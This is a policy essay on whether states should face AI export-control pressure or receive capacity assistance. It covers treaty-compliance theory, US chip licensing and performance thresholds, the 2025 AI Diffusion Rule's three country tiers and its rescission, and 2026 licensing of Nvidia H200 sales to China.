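# Which States Should Face AI Non-Proliferation Pressure and Which Should Get Capacity Assistance

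## Unwilling states and unable states

AI non-proliferation is the effort by governments to keep dangerous AI capability from spreading to states and groups that would misuse it. Governments have two broad instruments. Non-proliferation pressure denies a state technology or penalises it, for example through a refused export licence or a sanction. Capacity assistance gives a state money, training, computing power or legal help so that it can use AI safely and govern what happens on its territory. Most of the working rules are American export controls, written and administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). They mostly cover the specialised chips that companies use to train and run large AI models.

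The dangers usually considered are cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it and they cannot stop it. BIS has justified its chip rules mainly by military uses. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, listed weapons of mass destruction, hypersonic missiles and cyberattacks among the agency's concerns in its explanation of the October 2023 rules. Loss of control differs from these because a careless government with no hostile plans could also cause it.

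Suppose an exporter ships Nvidia H100 chips to an approved data centre abroad, and a year later they are running in a country where US law forbids them. Export lawyers call this diversion. A minister may have arranged it, or the customs service may have had nobody who could tell one server from another. The sensible response depends on which happened, because sanctions will not staff a customs service that a government cannot afford, and a training course will not reform a minister who took a share of the sale. The course may also teach the minister's staff what inspectors look for.

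### Intent and capacity

Whether a government wants to keep a rule is therefore a separate question from whether it has the means. Older treaties provide an example of each combination. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993), an article by two American lawyers on why states break their agreements, gives several of them.

West Germany appeared both willing and able to control nuclear exports, yet UN inspectors in Iraq found that the Iraqi weapons programme had drawn on suppliers in West Germany and the United States. A leak is therefore weak evidence that a government is unwilling or unable to control its exports.

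Many developing countries were willing to comply with the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, but lacked the means. Four years after its signing, only about half the members had fully reported their yearly use of ozone-depleting chemicals. A group of experts examined why and concluded that most of the others could not produce the figures without technical help.

The Soviet Union was able but unwilling to comply with its 1972 missile-defence treaty with the United States when it built an early-warning radar at Krasnoyarsk. The treaty allowed such radars only on the edge of the country, and this one was some seven hundred kilometres from the nearest border. The Soviet government maintained for years that the station tracked objects in space, then admitted the breach.

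Iraq lacked both the will and the means. It had promised under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build a bomb, tried to build one anyway, and had to seek the parts abroad. But the means it lacked were the capacity to build, whereas the states that failed to report on the ozone chemicals lacked the capacity to govern. The difference matters for AI because help with governing can also help a state build. For example, training engineers to run a data centre safely also teaches them how to operate one.

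Some states fall between the unwilling and the unable. They do not seek the forbidden technology themselves and could stop it from leaking, but they profit from letting it through. International fisheries show the same pattern. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, discuss eleven fisheries commissions whose members routinely broke catch rules. Monitoring was expensive, but the developed states among the worst offenders could have paid for it. They saw little reason to make their own fishermen obey rules that other countries' fishermen would ignore. The AI counterpart is a government that welcomes chip resellers and data centres for the jobs and tax revenue and does not ask who their customers are. Such a government has good reason to present itself as unable, since the claim is easy to make and may bring aid.

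### Why states break rules

The choice between pressure and assistance rests on an older argument about treaties in general. Chayes and Chayes thought that wilful violation was rare and that most apparent breaches had other causes. Treaty language is ambiguous, so two governments can read it differently in good faith. States lack the capacity to carry out what they signed. Social and economic changes also take time, so a state that is still making them can appear to be cheating if it is judged too early. Chayes and Chayes call these causes "defenses" in the courtroom sense, because they excuse the conduct if the other parties accept them. Deciding which states should face pressure over AI and which should get assistance is largely a matter of deciding which defenses to accept.

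For Chayes and Chayes, the capacity a state needs to comply with a treaty depends on whose behaviour the treaty regulates. Any government, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because only governments test them. To cut sulphur dioxide, however, a state has to pass a law, write detailed regulations, hire inspectors and change what power stations and drivers do. Controls on AI chips resemble the sulphur dioxide case, since private firms buy, house and rent out the chips. Because some states lack the capacity to comply, Chayes and Chayes favour help over punishment, and they consider sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. They note that the Montreal Protocol was the first treaty whose parties undertook to provide significant finance for developing countries' extra costs of compliance.

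Downs and colleagues accepted the finding that states mostly comply but denied that it supports this conclusion. In their analogy, a school board member counts wrong notes at concerts, finds that orchestras with fewer rehearsals make no more mistakes, and decides that rehearsals are useless. She has overlooked that these orchestras chose easier music. States also choose their treaties, and they may mostly sign those that require little of them. The relevant measure is what Downs and colleagues call depth, the difference between what a treaty requires and what the state would have done without it.

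They make the argument precise with a model of two countries that each start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. As the agreed cut grows, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from the treaty, so the threatened retaliation has to last longer. In their example, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to enforce a cut of 5 per cent, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot enforce one deeper than about 37 per cent. These numbers depend on the benefits they assumed, but deeper agreements need larger penalties wherever each side gains by cheating while the other complies.

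Chayes and Chayes saw the Montreal Protocol as a model of how funding can secure compliance, but Downs and colleagues observed that most of the emissions cuts came before ratification, which suggests that the treaty required little that states would not have done anyway. They also cited violations that neither ambiguity nor poverty could excuse. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, negotiated after the First World War, Japan built a cruiser 20 per cent heavier than it had announced. Perhaps their most useful case is oil tankers, which for more than two decades discharged oil at between three and thirty times the legal limit. A new agreement in 1978 required special ballast tanks and let ports detain ships that lacked the certificate. Detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect. Because the penalty fell on the ship, nobody had to decide whether its home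 government was unwilling or unable to comply.

Some of the evidence fits less well with the view of Downs and colleagues that deep cooperation requires enforcement. The arms treaties at the end of the Cold War made deep cuts with little provision for enforcement, which Downs and colleagues attribute to the collapse of the Soviet system. They may be right, though this explanation sets aside the best counterexample to their view. They also concede that new ideas, technology and shifting prices have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

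Still, it is hard to answer their central objection that a high rate of compliance with easy rules is very weak evidence of compliance with hard ones. The objection does not show that any particular breach was deliberate. On security treaties, the two sides are closer than their reputations suggest. Chayes and Chayes expected parties to demand stricter compliance where the stakes are high, and they cite the American pressure in the 1970s that ended plans for nuclear reprocessing plants in South Korea and Taiwan.

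The two views make different predictions about AI. If Chayes and Chayes are right, most diversion should result from untrained officials, unclear rules and governments still catching up, and it should fall once donors pay for a working export-control office. A time lag is plausible here, since BIS rewrote its chip thresholds about a year after first issuing them. If Downs and colleagues are right, states will readily keep a promise to publish a national AI strategy, but this will change almost nothing. A promise to turn away profitable data-centre customers, or to halt the training of a model, will fail unless the penalty for breaking it exceeds the gain, and the penalty needed will rise as AI becomes more valuable. Downs and colleagues also suggest limiting membership to states that will seldom need to defect, which would create a small, strict club and leave many countries outside it.

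A practical way to tell whether a state is unwilling or unable to stop leaks of chips and models is to give it the office, staff and training it needs and see whether the leaks continue. If they do, its claim that it can't stop them is much less credible. But this test takes years, and chips or models can leak in the meantime.

### What outsiders can withhold and what they can give

Chips are the easiest thing to withhold because they are physical goods that a few companies design and that have to cross a border. Remote access, the use of chips in another country's data centre over a network, is harder to police. CSET noted that under the 2023 rules, Chinese companies could no longer buy controlled chips for their foreign subsidiaries but could still rent time on them from cloud providers. BIS moved to narrow this gap only in November 2026.

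Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, are even harder to control, because whoever copies them can run the model. The Bureau of Industry and Security created a control on the weights of some advanced closed models in January 2025. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that the bureau announced within months that it would not enforce the rule and has since formally rescinded it. Governments can also restrict data and the know-how that engineers carry from job to job.

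Some of what outsiders can give is also on this list, including computing power, which they can donate as hardware or pay for as time in someone else's data centre. Donors can also train engineers and civil servants or help set up a regulator that understands AI systems. They can pay for an export-control office able to check that a buyer exists and is using the chips where it said it would, which serves the donor's interest as directly as the recipient's.

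### How an American export licence works

A licence is permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a particular shipment. The exporter first works out whether the item is on the control list, which for AI chips depends chiefly on total processing performance, or TPP. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced this measure after exporters complained that the previous one relied on the undefined word "operations". A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. If the chip supports several lengths, the highest result counts.

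The H100 makes a convenient example. Lockwood, in *peak FLOPS*, a set of notes on supercomputer hardware, counts 528 tensor cores on the chip, the units that do the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. Each performs 1,024 operations per clock cycle on 16-bit numbers, and the clock runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second:

528 × 1,024 × 1.83 billion ≈ 989.4 trillion operations per second

989.4 × 16 ≈ 15,830 TPP

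With 8-bit numbers the chip is twice as fast, and the product is the same. With 64-bit numbers the product would be only about 4,280, based on the speeds Lockwood tabulates. Nvidia also advertises a doubled speed for "sparse" calculations, but the chip does no extra arithmetic in that mode, and TPP leaves it out.

The full licence requirement covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, less than a third of the H100's figure. It also covers those with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance per square millimetre is high enough. BIS added this density test to catch modern chips that a buyer could use in large numbers, without restricting older and gaming models. It dropped its test of how fast chips exchange data because Nvidia had lawfully designed versions for China with slower links that fell below the threshold.

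The exporter then checks the destination. For many goods, this means consulting the country chart in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Supplement No. 1 to Part 738*, which marks the reasons for control that apply to each country. For AI chips, the regulations refer directly to the Country Groups in BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. Group A:5 contains close partners such as Japan and Germany. The D groups contain countries that raise some concern: national security (D:1), nuclear (D:2), chemical and biological weapons (D:3), missiles (D:4), or a US arms embargo (D:5). Chips above the threshold need a licence for any country in D:1, D:4 or D:5 unless it is also in A:5 or A:6, a further group of partners. Israel, for instance, is in D:4 but is exempt from this requirement because it is also in A:6. BIS has since added a few countries by name because of diversion risk.

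None of these headings refers to AI or to a government's ability to control what enters its territory. D:5 follows the State Department's list of arms embargoes, so Haiti and Somalia share a group with China and Russia. A country's classification can also change quickly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2019) moved Venezuela from a favoured group into D:1, D:2, D:3 and D:4 with a single rule, and American export law does not require the agency to invite public comment first.

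An exporter that needs a licence applies with a purchase order, and BIS generally limits the licence to the quantity on that order. According to the regulations as reproduced by CustomsMobile, the application also states the shipment's combined TPP. A thousand H100s come to about 15.8 million. BIS and other agencies then judge the application under a review policy, which usually matters more than the licence requirement itself. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant shows a reason to approve. Case-by-case review starts with no presumption, and under a presumption of approval the applicant can expect to get the licence.

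US export licensing depends on where a buyer is headquartered as well as where it is located. In CSET's examples from 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would probably refuse to license an H100 for a Saudi subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba but approve one for a Saudi subsidiary of the French company OVHcloud. It would probably also have refused an H100 export to China itself. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) changed the policy for China. Exports from the United States to China of chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 now get case-by-case review if the chips meet a limit on memory speed and the exporter certifies, among other things, that American customers will not face delays. The H100 is below the TPP threshold, though it would be well above it if TPP were calculated from the advertised sparse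 figure. Chinese-owned subsidiaries outside China still face a presumption of denial, so on paper it is now easier to export an H100 to Shanghai than to a Chinese company's data centre in Frankfurt. BIS expected the change to add about 100 applications a year, because firms are more likely to apply when denial is not presumed.

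## The 2025 American rule that sorted all countries into three tiers

BIS has tried only once to classify every country specifically for AI, instead of using its older Country Groups. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, it issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence to send an advanced AI chip to any country, then relaxed that requirement by different amounts for three sets of countries. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). BIS never enforced the rule, but its details still matter because it set a numerical figure for how much AI computing power almost every country could buy.

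### The three tiers

AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces the text of the rule, which names eighteen partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies based in these countries could buy chips for use there without a licence if they first signed a certificate promising not to pass the chips to outsiders, or rent them to outsiders for training the most advanced models. Once a buyer's purchases reached 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s, the seller had to file the certificate with BIS.

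The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the arms-embargoed countries in Country Group D:5, which included China and Cyprus. BIS kept its presumption of denial on export licences for all of them and for their companies' data centres elsewhere.

Every other country, including Switzerland and Yemen, fell into the middle tier, for which BIS wrote no list. Because the location of a company's headquarters mattered here too, a company headquartered in Poland could not use the top tier's exemption for a data centre in Germany.

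### How a middle-tier country could get chips

A university or hospital in the middle tier would probably never have needed a licence. Under an exception for small orders, a buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a firm could not get more by ordering through subsidiaries. The seller had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet issued with the rule, the overwhelming majority of chip orders fell under the small-order exception.

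Larger orders needed a licence, and the licences BIS granted for each country from the start of 2025 to the end of 2027 were capped at a total of 790 million TPP, or about 49,900 H100s. BIS would presume approval until a country reached the cap, then refuse further applications. Small orders and chips that had arrived before 2025 did not count towards the cap. The cap was the same for every country, including ones as different in size as India and Malta.

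A government could as much as double its country's cap, to about 99,800 H100s, by signing an agreement with the United States. The White House said these agreements would align a country's export controls, clean energy and technology security with American policy. BIS created a list of governments that had signed, which was empty when the rule came out.

The largest allocations were for individual companies. A data-centre operator based outside the bottom tier could apply to become a National Validated End User, an approved buyer for one country. The operator's allowance grew every quarter until 2027, as the table shows.

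| Route | Limit in TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | about 1,700 |
| National cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | about 49,900 |
| National cap with a government agreement | up to 1.58 billion | about 99,800 |
| Validated company, start of 2025 | 633 million | about 40,000 |
| Validated company, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | about 100,000 |
| Validated company, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | about 270,000 |
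| Validated company, 2027 | 5.06 billion | about 320,000 |

A validated company's chips did not count towards the national cap either. Two such companies could have installed 640,000 H100s in a country with a cap of 49,900. The cap therefore mainly limited buyers that BIS had not vetted.

To pass the vetting, an applicant had to meet the US government's security standard for its own sensitive cloud services, with no windows in the server rooms and either roving guards or an alarm system with a fifteen-minute response. It had to list its customers and end any dependence on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese companies. It also had to explain how it could show that the chips had not left the country, for instance by timing signals to nearby servers. The text is inconsistent about whether a government agreement had to come first. Under one paragraph, officials "may" seek assurances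 from the host government, while under another, an agreement is a condition of eligibility.

Companies based in the top tier needed only one approval to build data centres in most of the world, as long as they kept at least 75 per cent of their computing power inside the top tier and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. For a company as large as Microsoft, 7 per cent could be a great many chips, so a middle-tier country could end up hosting far more computing power than its cap allowed, though American firms would own it.

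### The control on model weights

A cap on chips achieves little if a company can send the finished model abroad as a file. BIS therefore also required a licence to export the weights of any closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) trained with 10^26 or more operations.

The H100 gives a sense of the size of this threshold. At 989 trillion operations a second each, 49,900 of them perform about 4.94 × 10^19, and

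10^26 ÷ (4.94 × 10^19) ≈ 2.03 million seconds ≈ 23 days

If the chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed, training would take about two months. A middle-tier country could thus have trained a model above the threshold by putting all the chips its cap allowed into one cluster, although BIS barred validated companies from training such models outside the top tier without permission.

Companies based in the top tier could hold controlled weights without a licence, and could store them in any country outside the bottom tier if the building was secure enough. Anyone else who applied for a copy faced a presumption of denial. A Swiss bank that wanted to run such a model on its own machines faced the same presumption as a Chinese one, though it could still use the model over the internet through the developer's service. The control also covered models that foreign companies had trained abroad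 on chips subject to American rules, as nearly all advanced chips are. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) expresses doubt that BIS could enforce this outside the United States.

The rule exempted published weights. BIS also exempted any closed model trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best published one, since there is little point in guarding a model when a better one is free to download. But the exemption for published weights gave developers in the middle tier an incentive to escape the control by publishing, which would spread a model far more widely than selling it to a few customers. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper by Barath Harithas for the Washington think tank CSIS, raises this problem and a practical limit on it. A developer who has to rent chips for training cannot easily prove beforehand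 that it will publish, so a cautious cloud provider might turn it away.

### What put a country in the top tier

BIS gave two criteria for the top tier, as quoted by Gibson Dunn. Governments had "implemented measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technologies", and their technology sectors would encourage firms to use advanced AI to support security and foreign policy interests shared with the United States. The first criterion concerns whether a country can and will prevent diversion, while the second is closer to a test of political alignment. A country could fail either one and be placed in the same tier, and the rule gives no reasons for individual countries.

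Poland plainly passed the second test. Like the Baltic states, which BIS also left out of the top tier, it had strongly supported American security policy, especially after Russia invaded Ukraine. CSIS infers that Washington wanted partners whose re-export controls and enforcement closely resemble its own, and that it saw some East European partners as diversion risks. That would make Poland a case of doubtful capacity. Yet BIS had long kept Poland in A:5, a group of close partners that also includes Switzerland and India. Taiwan was in the lesser group A:6 but still made the top tier, presumably because it makes most of the chips.

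Switzerland seems able to run a customs service. CSIS attributes its tier to its neutrality and India's to its history of non-alignment, which are matters of foreign policy rather than diversion. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were large investors in AI but stood outside Western intelligence-sharing. Singapore has capable institutions, but CSIS says American officials had flagged its region for diversion, and goods can be diverted through a busy trading hub without its government wanting it. Gibson Dunn counts Israel among America's close allies, so neither distrust nor incapacity obviously explains its tier.

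Gibson Dunn suggests that, in Washington's view, these countries' governments had all yet to adopt controls on AI chips and computing power like those of the United States and the top tier. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes the top tier similarly, as eighteen allies that had openly sided with Washington on China, above all on export controls. If that is right, the middle tier consisted of countries that had not joined a particular policy, whatever their reasons. Yemen could not have joined it, Switzerland had probably chosen not to, and Poland might have joined if someone had explained what was missing.

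Putting them together had a drawback, because the rule gave unable states a quota but no help. It also did not set out how a country could move up a tier. CSIS recommended clear requirements for promotion and proposed a "Tier 2A", with higher caps and quicker approvals for countries that had invested heavily in data centres and agreed to enforce export controls better. The rule as issued had detailed criteria for companies but hardly any for countries. An operator in Warsaw could work through a list of nineteen requirements, but the Polish government had no such list.

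### The case for the rule

BIS had found that Chinese companies were buying restricted chips through subsidiaries in countries where no licence was needed. If licences apply only in countries already known to be risky, buyers can move to another country. A worldwide requirement removes that option. CSIS adds that BIS could not police every data centre and so tried to reduce the number of spare chips in countries it trusted less.

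The White House also wanted the most advanced AI training to stay in the United States and its close allies, and the rest of the world to run its AI on American technology. A senior official told reporters that American models were six to 18 months ahead of China's (Defense One, 2025), so even a short delay seemed valuable. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) describes the rule as an attempt to set export and security terms for the whole AI market.

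CSIS, using data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, expected Malaysia's data-centre capacity to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 by 2027, which would make it the third largest in the world. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts of that. Chinese companies could rent chips in Malaysia to get around the ban on shipping them to China, and a cap would have limited this. But it would also have restricted investors who weren't trying to avoid the ban. Oracle, an American company, had planned to spend $6.5 billion there and would probably have exceeded the 7 per cent limit.

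The rule would even have eased restrictions on some countries. In parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, every purchase had previously needed a licence, but the rule would have exempted small orders.

### The objections

Nvidia called the rule "sweeping overreach" that would stifle innovation. Nvidia had a commercial interest, since the rule limited its sales to most of the world. Defenders could reply that most orders were too small to need a licence, and that the United States and the top tier already held more than three quarters of the world's AI data-centre capacity. On those figures, the caps would have affected only a few countries. Only four in the middle tier had plans for more than a gigawatt.

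CSIS found this reply too easy, because the few countries affected included Malaysia, Indonesia, the Gulf states and India, where one company alone was planning a three-gigawatt campus. CSIS also points out that telling a country it was never going to win the AI race is quite different from telling it that it may not try. This seems to best explain the Polish and Baltic grievance, which CSIS expected to be bitter. Even if the cap would never have stopped a purchase in Latvia, it showed Latvians that Washington trusted them less than it trusted Spain.

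The rule also divided the European Union's single market, with Germany in the top tier, Poland in the middle and Cyprus at the bottom. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* criticizes the rule for this.

Rhodium also warned that fixed caps could become obsolete. CSIS calculated that 50,000 H100s have the same computing power as about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or about 13,200 of the later GB300s. A capped country would lose no computing power, but its share of the world's total would shrink as everyone else bought faster chips. BIS had partly anticipated this. It planned to review national caps every year for the period after 2027, and it let a validated company's allowance grow eightfold in the meantime.

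CSIS did not expect countries short of American chips to turn to China soon. Huawei's best AI chip at the time performed 280 to 400 trillion operations a second, against 2,250 trillion for Nvidia's newest, and China was expected to need nearly all the chips it made. CSIS worried more that, over time, middle-tier states might pool their money to build adequate but less advanced chips, or rely on the free models that Chinese companies publish. The rule did not last long enough to test these forecasts.

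### Non-enforcement, a new draft and rescission

On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, and Under Secretary Kessler, who ran the bureau, told staff not to enforce it, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). CSIS had thought it more likely than not that the Trump administration would embrace and expand the rule, and Gibson Dunn had expected enough of it to survive that companies should prepare. The administration called the requirements "burdensome", according to the research firm Kharon. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes Kessler's promise to instead share American AI with "trusted foreign countries" and keep it from adversaries. Someone must still decide which countries are trusted, and the announcement gave no criteria.

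The instruction not to enforce the rule did not repeal it, so the tiers remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, whether BIS had acted properly. GAO accepted that the planned rescission was not yet a final decision. But, as the law firm Pillsbury explains, it found that the instruction not to enforce was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The Act requires agencies to submit their rules to Congress, and BIS had not submitted this one.

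A replacement reached other government agencies for comment on 26 February 2026 under the title "AI Action Plan Implementation". It would have required American approval for virtually all exports of AI chips to anywhere in the world, as Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) revealed in early March. The draft sorted purchases by size and largely dropped the sorting of countries:

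- For up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, equal to about 3,800 H100s at CSIS's rate of conversion, the review would be fairly simple. To qualify for an exemption, the seller would have to monitor the chips and the buyer would have to use software that prevents them from being linked into a larger cluster.
- A foreign firm that wanted up to 100,000 chips would need assurances from its government. Alper and Nellis, who saw the document for Reuters, noted that Saudi Arabia had already had to give these.
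- Installations of up to 200,000 chips could also require visits from American export-control officials.
- Above 200,000 GB300s for one company in one country, or about 758,000 H100s, the host government would have to take part. The market research firm TrendForce, citing Bloomberg, reported that only allies would qualify, and only if they made strict security commitments and "matching" investments in American AI infrastructure.

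Close allies would have lost the exemption that Biden's rule gave them, a change that Reuters' *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* highlights. That is hard to reconcile with the complaint that the earlier rule was burdensome. An advantage of the draft is that it would not have ranked Poland below Spain, because both would have faced the same steps for the same order. The demand for investment is harder to defend as non-proliferation, because a country's willingness to pay for data centres in America does not show that it can keep track of chips at home.

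The Commerce Department withdrew the draft rule on 13 March 2026 without giving a reason (Freifeld, *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*, Reuters, 2026). An official described the discussions as preliminary (*US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, Bloomberg Government, 2026).

Biden's rule formally remained in place for another eight months. BIS rescinded it on 15 November 2026 in a new rule that restricts remote access to advanced AI chips and requires licences for five countries BIS considers diversion risks, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. The rescission also ended the control on model weights, but BIS had already restricted models more directly. In June it ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, as Graylin and Rosenwasser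 describe.

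## China and the arms-embargoed countries

Now that the three tiers are gone, Country Group D:5 is again the harshest classification in American chip policy. BIS presumes it will deny a license for nearly every advanced AI chip bound for a D:5 country or for a company based in one. China is the main target of these controls and the clearest case of non-proliferation pressure in AI, though it is in D:5 because of an arms embargo unrelated to AI.

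### The countries in D:5

The current table from the Bureau of Industry and Security puts China in group D:5 with Russia, Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela. The group also contains Afghanistan, Burma, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, Haiti, Iraq, Lebanon, Libya, Nicaragua, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Syria and Zimbabwe.

BIS takes these countries from the State Department's list of arms embargoes, and the State Department refuses arms sales for many reasons. The United States embargoed arms to China in 1989, after the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square, and to the Central African Republic during its civil war.

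For AI, an arms embargo is only a proxy for hostile intent. It works tolerably well for China and Russia, because if Washington won't sell a government weapons, it probably doesn't want that government training military AI. It is a poor proxy for Haiti and the Central African Republic, which have no frontier AI programme and whose governments struggle to control their own territory. They are clearly unable states, but D:5 subjects them to pressure designed for China and offers them no help.

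BIS used a narrower list in its January 2026 chip rule, which requires exporters to name the buyer's remote users from only eight places: seven D:5 countries (Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela) and Macau, a Chinese territory that BIS treats like D:5. This is much closer to a list of governments that Washington considers hostile. But the same rule relaxed the review policy only for China and Macau, so Alibaba does not face a presumption of denial when it seeks an H200, the Nvidia chip at the centre of the rule, while a Haitian university still does.

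A country leaves D:5 when the State Department lifts its arms embargo, regardless of how well the country controls chips. Cyprus, which was in the Diffusion Rule's bottom tier, no longer appears in the D:5 table.

### Chip policy from 2022 to 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security first restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022, and tightened the thresholds a year later, as described above. In December 2024, its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) extended the bureau's reach over goods made abroad with American technology. China responded that month by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals used in products from semiconductors to ammunition, according to The Straits Times' *China warns Nvidia's Jensen Huang comeback doesn't end 'malicious' risks from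 US*.

The second Trump administration first tightened the controls further by banning exports to China of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). Trump later negotiated over the controls with China and approved sales of the H20 and a comparable AMD chip, which worried some members of Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a trade truce in South Korea in 2025, and China suspended its ban on the minerals. In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers.

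The truce rested partly on a tacit bargain that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions and China would keep critical minerals flowing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). If so, China won better treatment without promising anything about its use of AI, because it controlled minerals the United States needed, which gave it leverage that Haiti lacks.

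### The January 2026 rule

The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. It has the same TPP, well below the limit of 21,000 for case-by-case review, and its memory moves about 4,800 gigabytes a second, below the limit of 6,500 set by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900. Nvidia's newer B200 performs 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,250 × 16 = 36,000, far over the limit. In effect, BIS had made it possible to export the previous generation of chips, but the exporter has to meet several conditions.

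One is a cap on volume. For each chip model, the computing power exported to China and Macau may not exceed 50 per cent of what the exporter has shipped to customers in the United States since the model went on sale. If American customers had bought a million H200s, up to 500,000 could go to China. By comparison, the Diffusion Rule capped Poland at 49,900 H100s over three years. The cap on China ensures that the United States gets more of each licensed chip than China does, but not that China gets few.

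An independent American laboratory must also test a sample from every shipment, in the United States, to confirm that the chips are no faster than the application states. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, and Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that shipments to China from anywhere outside the United States still face a presumption of denial. The chips therefore have to enter the United States on their way to China. On entry they incur a 25 per cent tariff, which the government introduced alongside the rule with the same performance thresholds, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the chips are routed through the country and taxed as imports. The tariff raises the chips' price but does not reduce their military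 usefulness.

The remaining conditions concern the customer. The exporter certifies that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use and that no forbidden party will have remote access to them. The Chinese buyer describes how it screens its customers and secures its building. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that the buyer will not transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence without BIS's approval. Read literally, this would stop a cloud company such as Alibaba from publishing the weights of a model trained on licensed chips unless BIS agreed.

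BIS promises to check the certifications routinely by "any methods it deems appropriate", but it does not require an inspection in China, so most of the evidence comes from the buyer and reaches BIS through a seller that wants the sale. The buyers could also comment on the terms. Nvidia's lawyer Tim Teter told members of Congress that the Commerce Department had shared its proposed licence conditions with Nvidia in early 2026. Nvidia then asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps others for edits, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). The department replied that agencies have long discussed conditions with applicants. It is unclear whether the department accepted any edits.

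Consulting a buyer about conditions is defensible, since a condition the buyer cannot carry out protects nobody. It is harder to defend what happened in October, when a Chinese university with deep ties to the army bought H200s even though it was on an American export blacklist and the customer checks were supposed to prevent such sales.

### Approved chips and delivered chips

The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing figures in November. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to ship 3.4 million advanced AI chips to China and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, or about 26 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. If all the approved chips were H200s, their combined computing power would be more than 17 times Poland's three-year cap.

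Tencent got approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. All four are now on the Pentagon's list of firms it accuses of aiding China's military. According to Eastland and Ford in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in February 2026, withdrew that version of the list, and added them again in June, after the approvals. Tencent had been on the list since January 2025, so another department was licensing sales to it while the Pentagon was calling it a military company.

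*US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Under Secretary Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had arrived in mainland China and Hong Kong. By then Beijing was also restricting imports. It admitted the first H200s in August, for ByteDance and Tencent, under its own import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) adds that each company had to keep most of its US allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland.

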